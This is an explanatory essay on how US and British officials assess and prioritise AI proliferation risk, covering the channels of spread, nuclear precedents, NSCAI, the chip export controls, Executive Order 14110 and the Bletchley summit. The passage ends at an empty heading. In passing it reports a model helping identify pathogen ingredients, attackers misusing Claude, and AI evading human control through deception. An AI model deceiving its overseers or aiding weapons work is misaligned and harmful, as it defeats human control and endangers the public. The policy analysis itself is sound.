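# How senior government officials judge and prioritise the risk of AI proliferation

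## What AI proliferation means and what makes leaders take up a risk

AI proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to actors who could use them to cause serious harm, such as rival states, criminal gangs and terrorist groups. The term comes from nuclear policy, where stopping the spread of weapons has been a declared American aim since 1945. In AI it applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model that helps an engineer repair software can often help someone else break into it. Since 2018, presidents, ministers and their advisers, especially in the United States, have had to judge how serious the risk of proliferation is and what they would give up to prevent it.

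### Proliferation, diffusion and loss of control

Officials also speak of the "diffusion" of AI through economies and countries, usually meaning a benefit or a measure of market share. The same transaction can be described as diffusion or proliferation. An official who wants the Gulf to buy American would call a shipment of advanced chips to a data centre there diffusion, while a colleague who suspects that Chinese firms will end up using the chips would call it proliferation. The choice of word also depends on whose systems are spreading. American officials tend to use "diffusion" for their own country's systems, whereas CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses "proliferation" when Chinese systems spread abroad through free release and low prices.

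Loss of control is a separate danger, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's authority in ways the developer cannot readily stop. It can happen even if no hostile actor has obtained the system. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish it from misuse by malicious actors and rate several possible futures on both risks. They judge that if the US government gathered frontier development into one national project, the risk of misuse would be low and the risk of losing control high. The ratings are their own opinion, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an eventual halt to frontier development. The distinction does not depend on the ratings, because protecting a model from theft does not control how it behaves.

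### How a capability spreads

Suppose an American company trains a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes the code to exploit them. A rival state's intelligence service gets the model first, and later so does a gang that extorts hospitals. A model with similar abilities already exists. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, found and exploited "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's makers did not know about) in every major operating system and web browser.

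Analysts disagree about how much the two recipients would gain. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos*, a sceptical essay from another Washington think tank, points out that Russia, China, Israel and a few other cyber powers have had comparable abilities for some time, at greater expense. They employ thousands of hackers and often succeed, so a cheaper tool may not make matters much worse. A writer in War on the Rocks, a security journal, argues that Mythos could give nearly anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments used to hold. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the intelligence service gets more of what it already has at lower cost, while the gang gets something new, which Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* calls "malicious uplift". An official who worries about the service will therefore watch different channels from one who worries about the gang.

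Chips are the channel that officials have tried hardest to close. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that non-proliferation in AI usually means keeping AI chips from certain buyers through export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or persons. With enough chips, the rival state can train its own flaw-finding model and run many copies of it. The gang gains little from chips, because it could never train such a model and can rent the hardware to run a finished one. Export controls suit chips because chips are physical objects that someone has to make and ship. However, the controls work slowly and don't take existing models away from anyone who has them.

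Theft is faster. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. The thief is likely to be a state. *Verifying Restrictions* warns that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced one. Our rival service would then have the American model without paying to train it. Whether the gang gets it too depends on the thief. The same paper observes that a state that has stolen research secrets can guard them against further spread. It would have similar reasons to guard stolen weights. Export licensing does not prevent theft, but a government can set security standards for AI companies, share intelligence about attackers and prosecute those it catches.

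If the developer publishes the weights instead, the service and the gang can get the model on the same day. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models "spread cheaply once weights are released", according to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025). A government can act only before release, by testing the model or forbidding publication, and only on developers within its reach. A Chinese laboratory, for example, can publish whatever its government permits. Officials have disagreed for years over whether the benefits of open release justify this risk.

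Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and it requires no theft. A company in the rival state could put many questions to the flaw-finding model, collect the answers and train its own system on them. It would get an imperfect copy for far less than the original cost. The gang would benefit only if the company then published or sold the copy. Governments have tools against distillation, but these are hard to use because the company's questions can look like ordinary customer use. Governments can press developers to verify their customers' identities, help them share information about suspicious accounts, and penalise foreign firms that they catch.

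Those questions are sent through paid access, the ordinary way of selling AI, in which the company keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet. This is the easiest route for the gang. By the Brookings article's estimate, several hundred dollars buys access to frontier models that outperform all but the best human programmers. States use this route too. In 2025 China-linked groups used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure, in what Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe as the first publicly reported large-scale AI-assisted operation. Paid access at least lets the developer close an account or choose its customers from the start. Just Security reports that Anthropic limited access to Mythos through a programme named Glasswing, giving it to 11 founding partners and 40 further organisations so that defenders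 could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The government can require a licence for foreign customers and test models before release. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to permit this testing voluntarily for 30 days.

People and know-how form the slowest channel. Engineers take their knowledge of methods with them when they change employers, and published papers make methods available to everyone. This know-how would help the rival state build the next flaw-finding model, which is worth more to it than the current one, but the gang could not use it. *Verifying Restrictions* estimates that if the leading laboratories neither publish nor leak, outsiders must rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Visa rules affect this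 channel, as do "deemed export" rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. The strongest precedent for restricting know-how is the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons classified by default. To apply it to AI, a government would have to make much of the ordinary work of companies and universities secret.

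A determined rival may not need any of these channels, because it can build a comparable model itself. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. That estimate supports a wider objection to relying on limits to the spread of AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that such limits become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block useful applications along with harmful ones. It calls on governments to work also on reducing the harm from whatever spread occurs. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes that governments use the "adaptation buffer", the interval between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. On that view, a control that fails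 after seven months may still be worthwhile if organisations such as hospitals use the time to repair their software.

### How a risk reaches the top

Senior officials are those who can make such decisions or determine what the decision-maker sees: presidents and prime ministers, cabinet members, national security advisers, heads of agencies, and the deputies and staff directors who draft the options. An analyst who recognises the flaw-finding model as a threat is several steps below them. In the United States, she might work at an intelligence agency or at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. She has to persuade her own agency first. Staff of the National Security Council (NSC), who coordinate security policy for the president, may then call a meeting of the departments concerned. Issues that staff at this level cannot settle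 go to the deputies of the cabinet secretaries, then to the secretaries, and finally to the president. In Britain, officials write to their department's minister, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates departments, can take the matter to a committee of ministers or to a security council that the prime minister chairs.

A case from January 1969 shows how much the drafting matters. Richard Nixon's new administration had to decide whether to ratify the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. An interagency Review Group prepared an issues paper for the National Security Council. In a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* to Vice President Agnew, Kissinger explained that the paper included some arguments against the treaty that the group did not find valid, so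 that the council would know of them. He added that, in the group's view, ratifying did not oblige the United States to press other countries to join. The council met on 29 January. Afterwards, as a second *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1969) records, Kissinger sent Nixon a list of actions that the principal officials had already agreed, and Nixon initialled "Approve". A formal directive followed, and by then the view that the United States did not have to press other countries had become an order not to press them.

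Government analysts lack some of the information they need to assess AI risks and report them to leaders. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) observed that technical knowledge sits in a handful of companies, and the government depends on what those companies volunteer. The paper recommended that CAISI lead on AI risks among the agencies, and that the White House science office and the NSC jointly run a working group on AI and national security. Until such an arrangement works well, an executive who can telephone a cabinet secretary may reach senior leaders before an analyst's memorandum does.

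### Events, persons and interests

Many warnings rise partway through government and go no further. Political scientists have tried to explain this by looking at events, the beliefs of individual leaders, and the interests around those leaders.

The best-known account of the role of events is John Kingdon's, from 1984, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that flow more or less independently. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop ideas and solutions. The political stream consists of political factors such as the national mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams join during a brief opening called a "policy window". In that window a "policy entrepreneur", someone who has invested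 time and resources in a particular solution, ties it to the problem of the moment.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined the shocks that open such windows. He found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups often tried afterwards to widen the issue or contain it. Birkland (2018) thought Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad and preferred to limit the term to sudden, unpredictable events.

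If events drive leaders' concern about proliferation, that concern should rise sharply soon after a visible shock, whoever holds office, and the measures that follow should be ones somebody had already drafted. A danger that grows without a visible event should not raise concern. In the running example, the agenda stays the same while the intelligence service uses the model in secret, but when the gang shuts down hospitals, the president asks for options by the evening. This explanation is hard to test because a historian can nearly always find some event before a decision. DeLeo and colleagues concede that critics fault applications of Kingdon's framework for lacking rigour and defining its terms inconsistently. They also found that health, governance and the environment made up about two-thirds of its applications between 2014 and 2022, so there is little evidence of how well it explains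 secret decisions about national security.

In *All Options on the Table* (2021), Rachel Whitlark asks when leaders choose preventive war to stop another state from getting nuclear weapons, and finds that the leader's own beliefs matter more than institutional structure. She had made this argument in a 2017 article, which Volpe (2018) examines in detail in *Article Review 91*. She argues that leaders arrive in office with settled views. Pessimists expect each new nuclear state to bring accidents, war and imitators, while optimists expect the fear of nuclear war to make everyone cautious. A leader who is an optimist and also believes that the particular adversary can be deterred will not examine military options. John F. Kennedy, a longtime pessimist, had his government study ways to attack China's nuclear programme. Lyndon Johnson, whom Whitlark calls a "weak optimist", dropped those options.

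If she is right and the finding carries over to AI, leaders with different beliefs should respond differently to the same facts, and policy should shift when leaders change even if the danger does not. A fair test needs a record of each leader's beliefs from before the decision. Otherwise, an analyst may infer the beliefs from the decision and then use them to explain it. For AI, the relevant beliefs concern the technology as well as the adversary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, describes three views of the technology. Someone who regards AI as hype will think warnings about AI-assisted hacking are overrated. Someone who regards it as a normal technology will expect defences to spread over a couple of decades and keep the problem manageable. Someone who believes superintelligence is approaching will want a drastic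 change in regulation.

The explanation based on interests draws partly on the idea of a "policy monopoly", which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced in 1993. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that a monopoly controls both how people define an issue and who takes part in decisions, and that policy stays the same until the monopoly breaks. In AI, three interests come up repeatedly, namely large companies' access to officials, the investment and growth that depend on those companies, and rivalry with China. The rivalry is a reason to keep chips from Chinese firms, but it also gives an argument to anyone who wants American companies free of restraint. Helen Toner described this second use on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in a discussion of reported sales of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. She said companies claim that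 if America does not sell, China will. Her host objected that China cannot make such chips, and she agreed.

If this account is right, governments will act most readily when the cost falls on foreigners or on firms with few political connections, and will stall when it would fall on a well-connected industry. After the gang's attack on the hospitals, a government would fund hospital security long before it required the model's developer to hold a licence. A leader who imposed heavy costs on a favoured industry without being forced to by a shock would be evidence against the account.

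### The nuclear record

China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, looks like a textbook focusing event. Before the test, American agencies disagreed widely about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Analysts at the State Department and the RAND Corporation expected China to be cautious, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. One Pentagon office, however, projected 100 million American deaths in a war with China in 1980. The month after the test, President Johnson set up a ten-member committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. Its task was to study the dangers of a growing number of states being able to build the bomb, according to a White House release quoted in the note to Johnson's *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee*.

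The committee reported on 21 January 1965 that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" (*Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, Office of the Historian, US State Department). It thought that India or Japan might build the bomb in response to China, that Pakistan, Israel and Egypt might follow, and that Germany could hardly be expected to abstain. Its members began with differing opinions but unanimously recommended a worldwide treaty, a complete ban on nuclear tests, stronger international inspection, and economic penalties ready for quick use against any country that decided to build weapons. They saw an obstacle in that preventing the spread cut across alliances, weapons deployments, civilian nuclear programmes and trade, and the departments in charge of those would have to give it far greater weight than before.

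Johnson's advisers treated the report cautiously. In a memorandum quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told him that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had "real doubts", that there would be no public discussion for now, and that the president would probably want to reserve his position. A source note in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* shows that Johnson ordered that nobody outside a small circle of principal officials see the papers without his approval. American policy nevertheless moved in the direction the committee had favoured. Miller (2015) uses archival evidence to argue that fear of "nuclear dominoes" after the Chinese test turned policymakers from tolerating some new nuclear states towards opposing all of them, and that this produced the NPT in 1968. Arms Control Wonk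 (2009), a specialist blog, ranks the committee among the most influential and least known of its kind.

The case supports the explanation from events, but Johnson's advisers expected the test. On 15 September, a month before it took place, they provisionally ruled out a strike on the Chinese programme, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive. By Birkland's narrower definition, the test was therefore hardly a focusing event for these officials. It alarmed the committee because it had strengthened other governments' belief that a country of modest industrial means could build the bomb. An event can move officials by changing what they expect others to do, even when they expected the event itself.

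The case is harder for Whitlark's theory to explain. Volpe points out that the committee considered force against China and even sabotage of allies' programmes, although Johnson supposedly declined to consider such things. Whitlark answers that the members were outsiders and that commissioning them did not amount to active consideration. Volpe adds that Johnson inherited Kennedy's studies and may have concluded that it was too late. A broader caution in borrowing her theory is that it concerns the readiness to consider force, and how alarmed a leader is is a separate question from which instrument he will choose. Johnson, a weak optimist by her measure, went on to champion the treaty.

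Nixon inherited the treaty unchanged. Nixon (1969), in *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification*, declared on 5 February that he had always supported halting the spread of nuclear weapons, and that he had opposed ratification the previous autumn only because of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The secret directive that accompanied the decision was less enthusiastic. Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*, told the departments not to press other countries to follow, West Germany in particular. They were to show "a tone of optimism" in public while dissociating themselves from any plan to apply pressure. Four years earlier, the Gilpatric Committee had specifically called for strong pressure on Germany. *Nixon. NSSM 13-15. Box H-134* (2023), an archive's catalogue entry, shows that the administration did order a study of how it might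 influence key countries, so it gave the matter low priority but did not neglect it completely. The Senate approved the treaty in March by 83 votes to 15.

The 1969 case could be explained by the new president himself or by the American interest in the alliance with West Germany. There is a good argument for the second, because Johnson's government had worried about the Germans too, and the Gilpatric Committee split over whether they needed a share in a joint Atlantic nuclear force to keep them from wanting nuclear weapons of their own. That interest predated 1969, but Nixon gave it more weight. Events explain the least, since the only recent shock, the invasion of Czechoslovakia, had delayed the treaty. The gap between Nixon's message and his directive also matters for judging today's leaders. Historians know how little he meant to do because the directive is now public. Most of the equivalent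 papers on AI remain secret, and a speech in favour of preventing proliferation is weak evidence that the speaker gives it high priority.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes this point in arguing against ambitious controls on AI. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but the comparison holds only until a model has been trained. Unlike uranium, the model's weights can be copied, so a rival intelligence service and a gang can both run them at once while the original owner loses nothing.

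AI also differs from the atomic bomb in who owns it. The American government built the first bomb in its own laboratory at Los Alamos and could decide who learned what. Private companies built the leading AI models, and four of them expected to invest as much as $320 billion in 2025, according to Egan and colleagues' report. An official who wants to restrict a model must therefore limit what a domestic industry can do with its own product, which gives commercial interests an opening to influence the decision that they lacked in 1945.

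The optimists' argument about nuclear proliferation does not transfer easily to AI either, because it relies on deterrence. A state with a bomb is careful because it could lose its cities in retaliation, but a criminal gang has no cities to lose, and its victims may never learn who attacked them. An official who is relaxed about AI proliferation needs another reason, and the most plausible is that defenders will benefit faster than attackers. This is a serious possibility for models that find software flaws. The discovery that lets a thief into a hospital's network also lets the hospital fix the flaw, and controls strict enough to delay the thief may also delay the fix.

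Finally, a nuclear test is hard to hide. Within days of China's test in October 1964, governments around the world knew that a fifth state had the bomb, and President Johnson could appoint a committee on proliferation years before a sixth state had one. A criminal gang that acquires an AI model capable of finding software flaws has good reason to keep it secret, and a president may first learn of it when hospitals are locked out of their computers.

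## 2018 to 2023: from rivalry with China to dangerous general-purpose models

In 2018, before any AI-assisted attack was known to have shut down a hospital, Congress used a defence bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired them. Large technology companies helped to write NSCAI's *Final Report*, the first official American account of the danger from AI. The fifteen commissioners it lists include Safra Catz, Andrew Jassy and Eric Horvitz, senior figures at Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm.

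### What the Commission feared most

The interim report of November 2019 set out seven principles, among them that global leadership in AI should be a national security priority and that academic research should stay free and open. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that the report did not yet make final recommendations, so outsiders still had time to influence them. In October 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI sent a joint comment praising the Commission's separate papers on the pandemic and urging it to cover infectious disease and other non-traditional threats in the final report itself (GCRI, FLI and CHAI, 2020).

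The Commission approved that report on 1 March 2021. Inside Defense, a trade publication, observed that the Commission framed most of its findings around competition with China. The commissioners did not explicitly rank the dangers, but their remedies suggest that they put rival states first, accidents with AI-enabled weapons second, and terrorists and criminals third.

The NSCAI commissioners wanted to use trade law against China. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* put the cost of Chinese technology theft at $300 billion to $600 billion a year and argued that export controls should slow rivals' industries as well as keep sensitive equipment out of their hands. In *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the commissioners judged that controls on algorithms would probably fail because anyone could already get the algorithms, and that sweeping controls on general-use chips would badly damage American chip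 companies. They preferred to target the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would adopt a presumption against licensing exports of these machines to China, to keep America two generations ahead in chips. A Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, noted that regulators had long followed the two-generation rule as an unwritten policy.

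The blueprint also shows how little the government could do at the time. A 2018 law required the Commerce Department to list emerging technologies that needed controls, but by March 2021 the department had not named any. The commissioners called this delay unacceptable.

The commissioners worried that a poorly tested weapon might misread a situation and start a war that nobody wanted. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended a public statement that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, talks with Russia and China about how AI could destabilise a crisis, and "automated escalation tripwires" that would stop machines from widening a conflict on their own. The commissioners opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, arguing that no inspector could verify compliance without seeing the code and that Russia and China would probably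 not keep their promises. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commissioners' confidence in well-tested weapons with the common view among arms control and human rights groups that such weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war.

The report often mentions terrorists and criminals, but its proposals about them are less developed. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* warned that both states and non-state groups would use AI for propaganda, cyber attacks and possibly engineered pathogens. The weapons chapter conceded that regulation could do little about makeshift autonomous weapons built from commercial parts, and left those to intelligence sharing and the police. For advanced weapons, it proposed research into built-in locks against unauthorised users, which America might share with Russia and China, as it had shared nuclear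 locks with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Even on pathogens, the threat best suited to a small group, the commissioners returned to China, asking for warnings about BGI, a Chinese genomics company, as well as a broader biodefence strategy.

At the time, proliferation meant the spread of weapons. Helen Toner, at a CNAS (2021) event, named it as one of two broad kinds of risk from military competition in AI, giving autonomous drones as her example. Few people in government yet imagined a general-purpose model that anyone could ask about viruses.

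### "As large of a lead as possible"

After the Commission closed, Schmidt set up a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Its *Economy Panel Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists among its contributors Robert Work, the Commission's vice chair, and Matt Pottinger, who had been Donald Trump's deputy national security adviser. At the project's summit on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the two-generation rule that the Commission had wanted to make official.

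Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". His reasons were that computing multiplied progress in many other fields, including weapons, and that the controls imposed on Russia that year had shown that export restrictions could wear down an adversary's army. He said Russia was putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. That claim made the controls look more effective than they were, since investigators kept finding Western components in Russian missiles. But it suggests that the invasion of Ukraine had raised officials' confidence in export controls as a weapon, though it does not show whether the invasion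 changed their view of AI.

In late August the Commerce Department had already sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company. The letter covered Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of sales in one quarter were at risk. On 30 September Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, discussed technology competition with China at a public Brookings Institution event, *Global China* (2022). The general rules followed on 7 October.

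Those rules expressed Sullivan's aim as two numerical thresholds, and a chip that met both needed a licence for export to China. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800. The A100 met both thresholds. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which needed no licence because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The Commerce Department removed the data-exchange threshold a year later.

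According to *High Technology Competition*, the rules also restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, barred Americans from supporting Chinese development of advanced chips, and covered foreign products made with American technology. Allen (2023), a report on how allied countries saw the controls, calls them a reversal of nearly three decades of American policy. Earlier rules had depended mostly on the buyer and the intended use, while the new ones applied to China as a whole.

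The design of the chip rules fits rivalry with China better than an effort to prevent proliferation in general. The Commerce Department said that China was using advanced chips for weapons of mass destruction, military decision-making and surveillance, so in its account the rules kept a dangerous capability from a dangerous recipient. But the rules at first applied only to China, although a warlord or a criminal group elsewhere could misuse the same hardware, and they did not cover finished models, including open-weight ones. When the department extended licensing to dozens of other countries in October 2023, its main concern was that chips would pass through them to China.

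Sullivan's later account supports this reading. In the summer of 2025 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the original purpose was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input it could use against America. Generative AI then changed the administration's view of which technologies to restrict. He also defended restricting civilian buyers, arguing that Chinese technology companies have deep ties to the army and that no one can enforce a promise of peaceful use. The October rules therefore sought to stop proliferation to one state, mainly to preserve a lead. This purpose matters because a government that wants the largest possible lead must also advance as fast as it can, whereas one that only wanted to stop the spread could be satisfied if nobody advanced.

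The beliefs of Sullivan and his staff, along with a rivalry with China that Trump's officials had also treated as urgent, explain the rules better than events or industry influence do. Events explain the timing poorly because ChatGPT appeared almost eight weeks after the rules. Industry influence is also a weak explanation, since Nvidia lost sales and the technology executives on the Commission had recommended something milder, although Congress had just voted $52 billion for the chip industry, which made the rules easier for some companies to bear.

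### Who told Biden, and what they showed him

Some officials were worried about the models themselves before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reports that work on a study for the State Department, covering both the weaponisation of AI and loss of control, began that October. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its safety document included a section on weapons proliferation. OpenAI judged that access to the model was not enough to make a weapon but could shorten the research of someone trying to make one.

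President Biden heard about AI on several publicly recorded occasions in 2023. He discussed it with his council of science advisers on 4 April. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris, Sullivan and other senior staff met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and Biden dropped in. On 20 June he met outside experts in San Francisco, several known for their work on children's safety online, social media or racial bias in software. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the weights.

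Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the White House's work on AI. Ben Buchanan, a special adviser and scholar of cyber conflict, coordinated much of it. Arati Prabhakar advised on the science, and Sullivan and Chhabra handled national security.

The stories about what persuaded these people are weaker evidence. Reed told the Associated Press in October 2023 that the president had seen faked pictures of himself and his dog, had heard a cloned voice, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI that added to his worries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity consultant who had tested Anthropic's Claude, carried a box of test tubes into a meeting with White House officials in the spring of 2023. The tubes held ingredients that Claude had helped him identify for a possible pandemic agent. Sullivan recalled on the podcast that demonstrations, starting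 early in his time in office, "definitely made an impression on me".

Each of these accounts came from someone with a reason to tell a good story, and none shows that a demonstration changed a decision. Reed remembered Biden being alarmed by deception, in the form of the fake picture and the cloned voice, whereas Casagrande took his test tubes to officials. The material on weapons in Biden's executive order that autumn therefore probably owed more to his staff than to him.

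### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It covered civil rights, jobs and privacy, among other subjects, but its security provisions relied on a new category, the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

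The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. The first two concern proliferation and the third concerns loss of control, so officials had put both dangers into one legal definition. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model, presumably because users might remove them.

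The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies developing these models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. Because it was hard to predict which models would be dangerous, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote a better rule. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

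The order also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent efficiency, which is realistic for training, it would take about a month. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models, and no model known at the time exceeded the threshold.

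Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed a broader range of dangers than the chip controls but was less restrictive. It covered amateurs who might use AI to make biological weapons as well as the Chinese military. It asked American companies for information but did not require a licence to train or release a model. It also told the Commerce Department to examine the risks and benefits of open weights before recommending any policy on them. Most of the order depended on presidential authority alone, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

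### Sunak and Bletchley

In Britain the change came faster and is easier to date. On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that promised light regulation and no new AI regulator. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced a summit on AI safety. Sunak was prime minister throughout these ten weeks, so a change of leader cannot explain the change in priorities.

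Two investors did much of the work. Ian Hogarth, who had backed dozens of AI companies, became head of a new government taskforce on frontier models. In April he had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to build the most powerful systems. Matt Clifford prepared the summit with Jonathan Black, a senior diplomat. Clifford warned publicly in June that AI could soon help people make biological weapons or launch large cyber attacks. Sunak, who had studied business at Stanford and wanted Britain to be a home for the industry, was receptive.

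Sunak also had access to written assessments, which his government published in part. In a speech on 26 October he said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that terrorists might use it. He also raised the possibility of losing control of AI, but said nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. The government's paper on generative AI, which drew on intelligence assessments, judged that until 2025 the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, while greatly increasing the speed and scale of some threats. The speech and the paper are compatible, but the speech gave far more prominence to the extreme cases.

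Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. China signed too, two weeks after launching its own governance initiative. The declaration was not binding. Sunak's more practical results were the new AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, and an agreement that leading companies would let a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, test new models.

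The Americans did not fully share his emphasis. Harris, in London for the summit, announced an American safety institute. But she also asked in a speech whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man when he lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

### Whose agenda was it?

Politico raised the main objection in a series of articles that autumn. In October it reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid them with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Critics argued that the foundation's interest in catastrophic risk was drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination, and that the policies it favoured would benefit the leading laboratories, with which it had financial and personal ties. In December Politico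 reported that the RAND Corporation had received more than $15 million from the same foundation that year and had helped to draft Biden's order, including the reporting requirements. Matheny, the former commissioner, was by then RAND's chief executive and had worked in the Biden White House.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that the programme promoted particular policies and said that it brought technical expertise to a government short of it. RAND confirmed that it had helped with the drafting and said that giving policymakers research and advice was its ordinary work. The Commerce Department's empty list of technologies had shown that the government did need more expertise. But those who fund the experts influence which ones are available, even without telling them what to think.

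The influence also predated the fellowships. Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, and both Chhabra and Buchanan worked there before joining the administration. If outside money helped shape the security part of the order, it may also have shaped the chip controls by funding the research and careers of people who later wrote policy.

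The companies faced a similar charge. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of using fear in their lobbying to shut out open competitors. Meta had an interest in the dispute, since it released its models openly. Hassabis replied that he disagreed with most of what LeCun said and that governments needed to start discussing the risks before more powerful systems arrived. In Britain, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit gave the companies too much say and the people affected by AI too little.

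The strongest evidence for the charge against the laboratories concerns access, because three chief executives met the prime minister two weeks before he announced his summit. The evidence about motive is weaker. Altman asked the Senate in May for a licensing system, which would have burdened small rivals more than OpenAI, but Biden's order did not include one.

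## 2024 to January 2025: the Biden administration's controls

Biden's executive order had called for a separate plan on AI and national security, which his staff spent about a year preparing. He signed the result, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 24 October. It runs to almost 40 pages and has a secret annex that deals mainly with threats from adversaries. The memorandum focuses on frontier models and, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out, mostly ignores the older technology, such as face recognition, that had occupied defence planners for a decade.

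### What the memorandum told agencies to do

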